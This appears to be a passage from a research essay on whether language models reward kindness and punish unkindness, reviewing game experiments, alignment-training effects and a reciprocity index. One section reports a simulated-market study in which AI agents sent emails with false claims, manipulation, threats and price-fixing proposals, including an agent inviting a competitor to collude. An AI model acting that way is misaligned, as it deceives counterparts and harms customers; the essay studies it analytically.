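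All ten models punished at least as often on behalf of a third party as on their own behalf. In Tokyo, the people who punished on behalf of others were also the most generous. This pattern is weaker among the models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, punished on behalf of a third party every time but never cooperated.

### What reasoning changes

In each pair, the reasoning model cooperated less than its relative and punished its own partner less, but the size of the drops varied widely. With extended thinking, Qwen3-30B's cooperation fell from 100 to 0 and its punishment from 96 to 57, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation hardly changed and its punishment fell from 92 to 74. If reasoning makes models focus more on what they give up, it could make cooperation and punishment correlate across models even if nothing else connected the two, just as differences in wealth could among students. It would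 also probably reduce cooperation more than punishment, since cooperating means giving up 100 points and punishing only 6. But reasoning doesn't always make models less willing to give up points, because DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished for a third party slightly more often than their relatives.

Prompting the same model differently can have a similar effect. In a one-round public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when Li and Shirado had it write out 15 reasoning steps first. In one five-step example, the last step was about maximising self-interest, which may partly explain the drop. They didn't run the same test on punishment.

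In a longer version of the game, groups of four models played ten rounds and could respond to one another, because the prompt after each round included what the others had done. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less over time, and the drop was steeper when more of the group was o1. o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o. These changes are closer to reciprocity than anything in the one-round games, but GPT-4o was only withholding help, and o1 may have contributed more to keep the others contributing.

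### Rewarding and punishing in the same game

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let models both punish and reward one another by copying the experiment in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a community and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the community with sanctions then got 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. As in the human experiment, each token spent on another member either removed three of that member's tokens or added one.

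People had assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. All the models rewarded more than they punished, with punishment-to-reward ratios between 0.00 and 0.88. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that models may not understand deterrence and may favour positive interactions.

The ratio of punishments to rewards is poor evidence for this, because it doesn't measure how a model responds to being exploited. Suppose one group meets two free riders, punishes both and hands out 40 rewards, for a ratio of 0.05. Another group meets 40 free riders, punishes 10 and hands out 6 rewards, for a ratio of 1.67. The second group looks far more punitive, even though it left three-quarters of its free riders unpunished.

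Many of the models had nobody to punish. The table lists each ratio alongside how often the agents free-rode (contributed 5 tokens or fewer) and how often they chose the community without sanctions.

| Model | Punishments per reward | Free riding | Chose no sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0% | 0.4% |
| o1-preview | 0.08 | 51% | 52% |
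| o3-mini, low reasoning | 0.22 | 7% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 0.60 | 69% | 72% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 0.71 | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.88 | 30% | 30% |

Five of the nine groups had no free riders. Three others had many, and their share of free riding nearly matched their share of choices to join the community without sanctions. The simplest explanation is that almost all the free riders were in that community, where nobody could punish them. Averages can't prove this, but in one explanation for contributing nothing, o1-mini noted that nothing in that community enforces cooperation. In the human groups, by contrast, members of the community with sanctions punished free riders heavily at the start.

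The rewards are also hard to interpret. If each of the seven agents gives one token to each of the other six, everyone pays 6 tokens and receives 6, so nobody loses anything. Agents running on the same model are likely to behave alike, which makes this outcome easy to reach. Such rewards would not depend on kindness and could continue indefinitely. If the agents punished one another in the same way, each would lose 24 tokens.

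Some of the ratios are also based on very little data. Most come from five runs, but those for o1-preview and the high-reasoning version of o3-mini come from a single run, in which seven agents made decisions over 15 rounds.

The result for GPT-4o is a little more informative. Only 53% of its contributions were 15 tokens or more, so some agents probably gave less than others, yet they punished so rarely that the ratio of punishments to rewards rounds to zero. This fits GPT-4o's reluctance to punish a partner in Li and Shirado's game. The medium-reasoning version of o3-mini had no free riders either, but it assigned about seven punishments for every ten rewards, so it must have punished agents who contributed a moderate amount.

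Negative reciprocity means punishing people because they acted unkindly, so it matters whom a model punishes as well as how often. Judged only by how often it punished, a model that punished at random would look vengeful.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, while people's declined. Human contributions fall partly because conditional cooperators contribute less when others free ride, so the models may react less to how others treat them. But if every member of a group runs on the same model, there may be no free riders to react to.

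An experimenter could settle much of this by adding a scripted player to the group that contributes nothing in some rounds and everything in others, so that every model faces the same free riding and the same generosity. The experimenter could then measure how often each model punishes free riding and how often it rewards generous contributions, and compare these rates with how often it punishes and rewards average contributions.

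### Rejecting low offers

In the ultimatum game, the experimenter can choose the offers and so ensure that the model is provoked. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) tested how seven models respond to splits of $10, with 50 runs each. GPT-3.5 rejected more offers than people do, except when the offer was zero. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected fewer than people do. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B were closer to people on average, but they switched from almost always rejecting to almost always accepting over a narrower range of offers than people do.

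A single person with a fixed threshold would also switch that abruptly. Human rejection rates fall gradually as offers rise because different people have different thresholds. A model can therefore match the human average without reproducing the differences between people, and researchers need those differences to study whether the people who reward are also the ones who punish.

Zakazov and colleagues tried to create such differences by describing a personality in the prompt. Models with an agreeable personality accepted more low offers, as agreeable people do. But those high in openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas) accepted fewer, the opposite of what an earlier study had found in people. Raising a trait step by step also didn't always move a model's choices steadily in one direction. Giving models varied personalities and then correlating their rewards with their punishments would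 therefore be weak evidence about people.

The ultimatum game can also disagree with other measures of punishment. In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly the same lowest acceptable offer, 10 and 9 points, so a researcher who used only the ultimatum game would have concluded that the two models punish equally. But in the punishment game, GPT-4o punished its partner in 13 of 100 trials, and Gemini did so in all 100. Gemini's result can't be explained by how many points punishment destroys for each point given up. If Gemini rejected an offer of 17 points, it would lose 17 and the proposer would lose 83, or about five for each point Gemini gave up. That is the same rate as in the punishment game, yet Gemini would usually have accepted the offer. Perhaps it treats keeping a gift without returning anything as a worse offence than making a low offer.

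Rejection doesn't count as costly punishment if it leads to a better offer. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a rejection started another round, up to a total of five, and the prompt assigned each agent a greedy, fair or selfless outlook. A greedy responder could turn down $3 in the first round to try for $5 in the second. The agents almost always chose strategies that matched their assigned outlook, so the 2,700 games show how well models follow a role in bargaining but provide little evidence about whether a model would give up money to punish someone.

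The same model can also play differently in different set-ups. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Some played like a purely selfish player, some rejected low offers as people do, and some gave away more than half. Llama-3.3-70B gave away nearly everything when it made offers to another AI on its own behalf, but its average offer was about 70 percentage points lower when it advised a human. Offers come before the other player has done anything, so they don't measure reciprocity. But a model's willingness to reward or punish might also depend on whether it is playing for itself or for a user, and most experiments test only one of these situations.

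### Emotion as a cause of punishment

Anger and gratitude are plausible causes of human reciprocity, so researchers have tested whether descriptions of emotion change what models do. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a small reasoning model called Qwen3-4B. They either described an emotional state in the prompt or shifted the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with that emotion.

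Sadness and disgust both made the model reject more unfair offers, as they do in people. Sadness also made it give more in a game where it divided money with a partner who could not respond. A general increase in responsiveness might explain both effects of sadness, as with the emotional people who reward and punish more than others. Goodwill would not explain both, since it should make a model more generous and less punitive. But the partner in the giving game had done nothing kind for the model to repay, so the experiment doesn't show that sadness strengthens positive reciprocity.

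It is also unclear whether the emotion worked as it does in people. When the prompt included an emotion, the model reasoned calmly from it as a premise, along the lines of "I am afraid, so I should avoid risk". The effects were often extreme. In a gambling task, for example, a model prompted with mild fear never gambled. The model may have been working out what a sad or frightened person would do. Changing the model's internal activity instead produced more gradual, human-like patterns, but smaller and less reliable effects.

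In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models observed unfair treatment and decided whether to pay to punish it. The paper concludes that cost may matter less to models than emotion does when they punish on someone else's behalf. The German survey found hints of something similar in people. If cost also matters less for punishment than for reward in models, comparing the two at a single price could be misleading, and an experimenter would have to vary the price of both.

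### General principles and specific choices

Questionnaires would be a quick way to measure reciprocity in models if their answers predicted their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested this in *Alignment Revisited* for several kinds of preference, including reciprocity. They asked models four general questions about reciprocity, each in 11 wordings, and then had them choose what to do in 23 specific situations. The gap between answers and choices is the difference in how often a model favoured the same principle in each. For example, if a model endorsed a principle in 9 of 11 general answers and followed it in 5 of 10 situations, the gap would be 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

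GPT-4.1's average gap for reciprocity was 0.62, larger than its gap for moral dilemmas, risk, fairness or a group of miscellaneous choices. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average gap for reciprocity was 0.29. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it refused to take a side on about 84% of the general questions.

A gap isn't always an inconsistency, because the situations deliberately varied things such as cost and what other people were doing. Someone who believes in returning favours may reasonably stop when doing so becomes too expensive. The averages are also uncertain because they come from only four general questions, and GPT-4.1's gap ranged from 0.27 on one to 0.90 on another.

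The study's bigger limitation for this topic is that it didn't report rewarding and punishing separately. A model might endorse returning favours but fail to do it, or reject revenge but then retaliate. Both would produce a gap between what the model says and what it does, and because the measure ignores the gap's direction, an average can't distinguish them. To see whether models overstate how readily they return favours and understate how readily they retaliate, as people may, researchers would need to calculate separate signed gaps for rewarding and punishing.

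A model's explanation of a particular choice may not be reliable either. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive of two dating partners when the prompt called the model Peter and the richer one when the prompt called it Kate. Its explanation was about compatibility and didn't mention gender. This is a reason for caution about inferring models' motives in games from their explanations. Llama-3.3-70B's explanation that a large contribution might influence how others reward and punish it made the contribution sound strategic, but may not describe what produced the choice.

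*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how much trustworthiness 20 models, including some from the GPT-5 family, expect from trust game players. These expectations helped to predict how GPT-4.1 itself reciprocated. A model may therefore return little because it expects that people normally return little, not because it is unwilling to reward trust.

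### Newer models and a simulated market

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given the current leading models separate, costly options to reward kindness and punish unkindness. Several studies from 2026 cover part of the question. For example, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. However, defecting in return is withholding help or self-protection rather than costly punishment.

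*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a less artificial test. Agents based on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year, usually against three competitors. Their instructions were to make a profit and did not mention honesty. Li and colleagues used a language model to check 2,583 emails between the agents for misconduct, which they defined as false factual claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices or otherwise collude. About 12.6% of the emails contained misconduct.

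Agents were more likely to send an email containing misconduct if at least one of the last five emails from the same competitor had contained it. The odds were 1.65 times as high (95% interval 1.25 to 2.18), which would raise a misconduct rate of 10% to about 15%. Some agents may simply behave badly and attract others that do, so Li and colleagues also compared each agent with itself. In that comparison the odds were 1.42 times as high, which would raise 10% to about 14%. An agent's own earlier misconduct predicted misconduct in its next email about as well as its competitor's did.

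This looks like negative reciprocity, but much of it could be something else. About a fifth of the misconduct was collusion. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts. A competitor that agreed would have answered misconduct with misconduct, but the two would have been cooperating at their customers' expense, which is, if anything, closer to returning a favour.

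False claims made up about 65% of the misconduct, and an agent can't retaliate against a lie it hasn't noticed. Many of the claims may not have been lies, because most concerned past payments or deliveries and the agents' reasoning almost never showed an intention to deceive. Two agents with poor records could easily exchange false claims about the same missing delivery without either trying to hurt the other. Threats would be better evidence of retaliation, especially if an agent carried them out even though doing so left it worse off, but false claims and collusion account for most of the overall figure.

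The study was also observational, so something that affected both agents at the same time could have produced part of the link. For instance, senders were more likely to commit misconduct when they were low on stock, and competitors in the same location may run low together.

Because agents in the simulation could transfer money and products to one another, researchers could check whether an agent that had received help later helped that competitor more than others, and whether an agent that had been cheated gave up profit to harm the one responsible. Comparing these responses in the same models would test whether positive and negative reciprocity are separate dispositions much more directly than counting bad emails that follow bad emails.

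## Does alignment training make models generous but reluctant to punish?

The way companies train assistants may explain why GPT-4o usually cooperated and rarely punished its partner. A company first trains a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Alignment training then shapes how the model behaves, for example by using people's ratings of its answers. If people rate kind answers higher than hurtful ones, a model could learn to return every favour and overlook every slight, much like Ana.

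This explanation combines three claims, and any of them could be false:

- Assistants reward readily. Evidence against this would be assistants that keep whatever a trusting partner sends them.
- Assistants hold back from punishing. Evidence against this would be assistants that pay to punish about as often as they pay to reward, at the same price and after equally strong provocation.
- Alignment training causes the difference. Evidence against this would be base models that already show it, or a difference that comes and goes with reasoning or the wording of the prompt.

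### Which assistants fit the description

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models on games that 112 people had played in an earlier experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player knew what the first had chosen. In the ultimatum game, the players split 100 points, or got 10 each if the offer was rejected.

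| | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the partner cooperated | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Returned points in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejected unequal offers, all versions | 9% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejected an offer of 15 points | 19% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o largely fits the pattern of being generous but reluctant to punish. In one version of the trust game, it could keep 80 points and leave its partner with 20, or leave both with 50. It chose the equal split 86% of the time. In the ultimatum game, it rejected only 4% of offers of 20 points, although by rejecting it would lose 10 points and the proposer would lose 70. It was much more willing to punish when it had fewer points to lose. Rejecting an offer of 15 meant losing 5 points while the proposer lost 75, and GPT-4o rejected that offer more than twice as often as people did.

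The other two models, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, never rejected an offer, but they weren't generous. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 are assistants too, and both usually paid to punish a partner in Li and Shirado's game. The description therefore fits only some assistants.

Even GPT-4o may not be reciprocating. Lu and colleagues summarised its choices with a model of preferences, in which finishing a point ahead of its partner counted as much as losing 0.61 points, compared with 0.24 for people. Finishing a point behind counted only as much as losing 0.04 points, compared with 0.16 for people. A player with those preferences would return points and accept most low offers however the other player had behaved, and only a neutral baseline could rule out this explanation.

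### Comparing a model before and after training

The most direct way to test the effect of alignment training is to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Both learned from the same pretraining text, but the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

Teo made this comparison in the public goods game with Qwen 2.5, a family of small models whose weights anyone can download. The first-round coefficient for alignment is −0.120. It describes base models relative to tuned ones, so the negative sign means that the tuned models contributed more. Because the variable is standardised, the full gap between the two versions is twice the coefficient. If contributions are measured as a share of the 20 tokens, as seems likely from the size of the figures, the tuned models gave about 5 tokens more in the first round and 3 more in rounds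 6 to 10. Tuning affected first-round contributions more than model size, framing or any other setting that Teo varied.

Some of that gap may come from the prompts. The tuned models had to reply with a number, while the base models had to complete a sentence about how much a participant places in the pot. A first-round contribution also can't reward anyone, because nobody has acted yet. The result is therefore evidence of more goodwill, not more positive reciprocity.

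Teo came closer to measuring reciprocity by telling models how much the others would contribute. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, a response similar to that of people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more. However, Teo compared models of different sizes, not base models with tuned ones.

There is no such comparison for punishment either. Adding a punishment stage lowered the tuned models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raises people's by about 12. This may be partly because the models often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which isn't negative reciprocity. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. The main problem with small models like these is that they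 choose targets badly, not that they are reluctant to punish.

Teo also found little sign of retaliation: how much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relationship to how much it gave in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). But the punishment prompt printed in the appendix lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier punishment, so the agents couldn't have retaliated unless they had other information. Punishment was also anonymous, so even an agent that noticed its losses wouldn't have known whom to blame.

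Teo's software recorded zero punishment whenever it couldn't read an answer. Base models are probably worse at following an answer format, so extending the comparison to them with this method could make them look more reluctant to punish than they are.

A different kind of training can make a model reward less and punish more. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few hundred worked examples of self-interested play in the prisoner's dilemma. In one test, the fine-tuned model returned points in 9% of trust games, down from 95%, and rejected 96% of offers of 20 points, up from 4%, even though a selfish player would have accepted those offers. If so little training can reverse both generosity and reluctance to punish, developers' much longer training could plausibly have created them. But the experiment started from a model that already had alignment training, so it can't show where these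 tendencies came from.

### A preference for doing nothing

The best evidence that alignment training could suppress punishment comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that assistants had a much stronger omission bias than people, which is a preference for causing harm by doing nothing over causing equal harm by acting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* puts the bias at 45 percentage points for the models and 5 for people.

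Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the researchers looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had a strong omission bias. So fine-tuning in general can't be the cause, and chatbot training probably is, at least in this model.

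If models' bias toward inaction carries over to games, it should make them punish less, because punishing requires acting to cause harm, while letting an offence go requires nothing. It should also make them reward less, because rewarding requires action too. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the four assistants in the study chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases. The bias would make a model generous but reluctant to punish only if it applied mainly to harmful acts.

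Researchers can separate a dislike of punishing from a preference for inaction by changing what happens if the model does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this change in 218 moral dilemmas. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering if asked. In the other, he will do it unless someone stops him. Anyone who doesn't step in in either version prefers inaction, whatever happens to the deer.

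The same method would work in a game. An experimenter could ask a model whether it will give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who robbed it, and in another run announce that both deductions will happen unless the model cancels them. A model that is reluctant to punish would decline in the first run and cancel in the second, while a model with omission bias would leave things as they are in both.

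Across the eight models Lee and colleagues tested, the share of dilemmas in which the model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For Llama 3.1 it was 49% at 8 billion parameters and 11% at 70 billion, although both models were instruction-tuned. So even if tuning creates the bias, other factors also affect its strength. The rates overstate how common the bias is, because the selection procedure favoured dilemmas that tend to provoke it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's low rate is consistent with its readiness to punish in Li and Shirado's game, but one model isn't enough to establish a link between inaction bias and reluctance to punish.

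### Seeing less malice

Models might also punish less because they judge people more favorably. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a scenario about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. In some versions, the doctor reports him. People and models rated possible motives on a six-point scale. Gemma 4 rated the doctor's intent to harm his colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. Four Claude models and five models from other developers also gave lower malice ratings than people did to a doctor who reported the fraud.

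The gap was larger when people and Gemma 4 explained a similar whistleblower's behaviour in their own words. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. Gemma could recognise malice but needed a reason to suspect it. When one added sentence gave the whistleblower a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55% to 93% of its answers.

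Training might have taught Gemma to underreport the intent to harm that it suspects. Wu and Shi tested this by estimating from the model's internal activity how strongly it represented each motive. For intent to harm, these estimates matched its ratings, so it didn't seem to be underreporting. For duty and concern for others, its ratings were higher than the estimates.

None of this shows that alignment training is the cause. Wu and Shi also ran the base version of Gemma, but its ratings were nearly the same for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite, so they couldn't be usefully compared with the tuned version's. The base version's internal estimates of malice were no higher than the tuned version's, so there is no sign that training lowered them.

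The study didn't test whether seeing less malice leads to weaker retaliation, but the formula with ρ and k shows how it could. With a ρ of 1, Carl was willing to spend $1 to take $3 from Dana when her act had a k of −0.5. If he reads the same act more charitably and gives it a k of −0.3, taking the $3 is worth only 90 cents to him, so he doesn't punish her. If he reads kind acts charitably too, he'll also be more willing to reward them. He would then look generous and reluctant to punish, even though the same ρ applies to both kind and unkind treatment.

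There are reasons to doubt that this happens in games. The whistleblower hadn't harmed the person or model judging him, and many people would admire what he did. Models also weren't charitable to everyone. When the doctor kept quiet about the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others lower than people did. A partner taking 30 points also leaves less to interpret than a story about a hospital.

People punish much less when dice determine the harm, so their judgement of intentions affects how much they punish. An experimenter could test whether the same is true of models by having a partner rob the model, adding a sentence about the partner's grudge against it in half of the runs and an irrelevant sentence in the rest. If models punish weakly because they see little malice, they should punish more when told about the grudge.

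### Reasoning and differences between developers

Reasoning can explain why some models are reluctant to punish, but it tends to remove their generosity too. In Li and Shirado's pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning models were less generous and punished less, and o3-mini and o4-mini showed neither generosity nor punishment. Companies also create reasoning models through additional training, so comparing o3-mini with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

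Lee and colleagues found that omission bias fell on average when models reasoned before answering or first stated a moral principle. It rose when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. Reasoning could therefore make a model more or less willing to punish, depending on whether it reasons before or after giving a first answer.

Differences between developers are a bigger problem for the idea that alignment training has one typical effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models, whose cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to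 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models.

These models are all assistants, so alignment training evidently doesn't make every model generous. Different training methods might still push models in different directions. But developers also use different pretraining text, so we can't attribute a difference between companies' models to alignment training alone.

Models with similar cooperation rates can also have different motives. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Of the two, only Claude's behaviour suggests that it is willing to give something up without a later gain.

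Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation rate of 8.3% is a reason for caution, because the same model almost always cooperated in Li and Shirado's version of the game. Its training was the same in both studies, so the difference must come from how the researchers set up and described the game.

### How much the prompt matters

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o two sets of instructions for the same games. The original set was written for people in a laboratory and told them, for example, to raise their hand if they had a question. The refined set was shorter and told the model to make the decisions it thought would maximise its points.

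| GPT-4o's choices | Original instructions | Refined instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the partner cooperated | 95% | 98% |
| Cooperated after the partner defected | 95% | 2% |
| Returned points in the trust game | 97% | 95% |
| Rejected unequal offers | 8% | 8% |

With the refined instructions, GPT-4o's forgiveness rate, P(C|D), fell from 0.95 to 0.02, and the model went from looking kind to everybody to looking like a strict reciprocator. But defecting in return isn't costly punishment, so neither figure shows how willing the model is to give up points to punish. Rejecting an offer does make the model lose points, and the rejection rate didn't change with the new instructions.

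The instruction to maximise points probably doesn't explain the change by itself. It should also have reduced cooperation with partners who had cooperated, since defecting against them earns more points too. GPT-4o may have misread the question about defectors. When Lu and colleagues told it to be purely self-interested in another test, it cooperated with defectors 34% of the time, even though this lost it points.

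A different addition to the prompt made GPT-4o punish more without changing how often it rewarded. When Lu and colleagues asked it to consider whether its choice would lead to good outcomes if the other player acted the same way, it rejected 96% of offers of 20 points, up from 4%. It still rewarded cooperation and trust 99% of the time. GPT-4o can therefore still punish after alignment training, though the training may have made not punishing the default. Encouraging a model to act morally can also make it less lenient, as it did here.

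The wording of a question can also affect how punitive a model seems. According to Dolan, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 that had a strong omission bias also answered "no" too often. Such a model would seem lenient if asked whether to punish an offence, and vengeful if asked whether to let it go.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that newer models have different biases of this kind. Without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to choose the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, when not asked to reason, tended to approve of whatever the question proposed, even after Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Swapping the order of the options would correct for part of Claude's bias but none of Luna's. To correct for Luna's, an experimenter would have to ask both whether the model approves of punishing and whether it opposes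 punishing, then average the two results.

### An experiment that could decide

To find out what alignment training does, researchers would need several model families with versions saved at each stage: after pretraining, after training on example answers, after training on human ratings or written principles, and after any training in reasoning. Every version should get the same prompt, written as a text to complete because base models don't reliably follow instructions. The researchers could read the probability the model assigns to each choice, which avoids unreadable answers. They would also have to check that each version understands the payoffs, since a base model that chose at random would seem indifferent to how others treat it.

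Each model would face a scripted partner that had given it points, taken points from it or done neither, with no further rounds. The model could then give up some of its own points to add to the partner's points or reduce them. The number it had to give up would vary over the same range for both options. Runs would vary the wording, the order of the options and what happens if the model does nothing.

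The neutral partner is essential, as some invented results show:

| | Base model | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards a kind partner | 40% | 70% |
| Rewards a neutral partner | 20% | 50% |
| Punishes an unkind partner | 35% | 27% |
| Punishes a neutral partner | 10% | 2% |

Compared with a neutral partner, a kind partner raises rewarding by 20 percentage points in both versions, and an unkind partner raises punishing by 25. Training has therefore added goodwill towards everyone and left both kinds of reciprocity unchanged. Without the neutral partner, training would seem to have strengthened positive reciprocity and weakened negative reciprocity. Alignment training would have weakened negative reciprocity specifically only if the 25-point response to unkindness had shrunk and the 20-point response to kindness had not.

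That pattern would also have to appear under most wordings and in most model families. Each family provides only one comparison between a base model and its tuned version, no matter how many times the models are run. If training had no consistent effect, six families would all change in the predicted direction by chance about once in 64 times.

Knowing the training stage at which a model begins to punish less would help identify the cause. A drop that appears only after reasoning training would be evidence against alignment training as the explanation. If the drop disappears when punishment is the default, omission bias is the more likely cause. If adding a sentence about the partner's grudge reverses the drop, the model had probably been interpreting the partner's motives too charitably.

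## What a single reciprocity score hides

Researchers who compare many agents often want one number for how reciprocal each agent is. A common choice is the reciprocity index, which subtracts an agent's forgiveness rate from its reciprocation rate:

reciprocity index = P(C|C) − P(C|D)

An agent that always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects, scores 100 percentage points, the maximum. An agent that ignores its partner's moves scores zero, and one that cooperates more often after defection than after cooperation has a negative score.

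In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso calculated the index for 25 models that played ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Nine frontier models played only against scripted strategies, such as always defecting, while the other 16 also played one another. The table gives the percentages for seven of the models.

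| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.0 | 5.9 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 |

The index distinguishes extreme cases well. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly responds to what its partner does, and GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of it. But the index is a poor guide to what kind of reciprocity an agent has, or whether the agent would give anything up to reciprocate.

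### Equal scores for different agents

An agent that cooperates 100% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection scores 60 (100 − 40). So does an agent with rates of 60% and 0%. Suppose each agent plays a copy of itself, starts by cooperating and then reacts only to the other player's last move. The first agent and its copy always cooperate. The second agent and its copy each have a 60% chance of cooperating in round 2, 36% in round 3 and about 1% in round 10.

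In the long run, two copies of an agent cooperate at a rate of

P(C|D) / (1 − index)

with the index written as a fraction. For the first agent this is 0.4 / 0.4, or 100%, and for the second it is 0 / 0.4, or zero. Among agents with the same index, how often copies cooperate therefore depends entirely on how forgiving they are.

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 Nano have nearly the same score in the table, but the formula predicts that copies of DeepSeek R1 would cooperate 32% of the time and copies of GPT-4.1 Nano 8%. Against all their opponents in the study, the two models cooperated 37% and 15% of the time.

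A score of zero is even less informative. An agent that always cooperates gets zero, and so does one that always defects.

### Mostly a measure of cooperation

The forgiveness rate was below 10% in 20 of the 25 models, while reciprocation rates ranged from 2.1% to 92.8%. Subtracting the forgiveness rate therefore hardly changes the ranking, and the index correlates 0.97 with the reciprocation rate alone. It also correlates 0.91 with how often the models cooperated overall, so anyone who used the index to test whether reciprocal models make better negotiators would mostly be testing whether cooperative models do.

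Differences in forgiveness can also depend on very few decisions. Affonso classifies models that reciprocate more than 60% of the time as "grudge-holders" if they forgive less than 3% of defections. Gemini 3 Pro forgave about 5 of 181 defections and counts as a grudge-holder, while Claude Opus 4.5 forgave about 7 of 172 and counts as a "strict reciprocator". GPT-4.1 forgave about 3 of 195, which should make it a grudge-holder too, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

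### Retaliation that costs nothing

A low forgiveness rate isn't evidence of costly punishment, because defecting against a defector earns more than cooperating. A high reciprocation rate may be purely strategic. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round but still scored 74.7. The study also included an ultimatum game and a game in which models could pay to punish on behalf of a third party, but the index leaves both out.

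The reciprocity index can even fall as an agent becomes more vengeful. Suppose a partner defects once, in round 3 of ten, and otherwise cooperates. An agent that copies its partner's last move defects only in round 4. It cooperates after every cooperative move, so it scores 100. An agent that never forgives defects in all seven rounds from round 4 onward. The partner makes eight cooperative moves before the final round, and this agent cooperates after only two of them, so it scores 25.

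### Rewarding kindness or withdrawing cooperation

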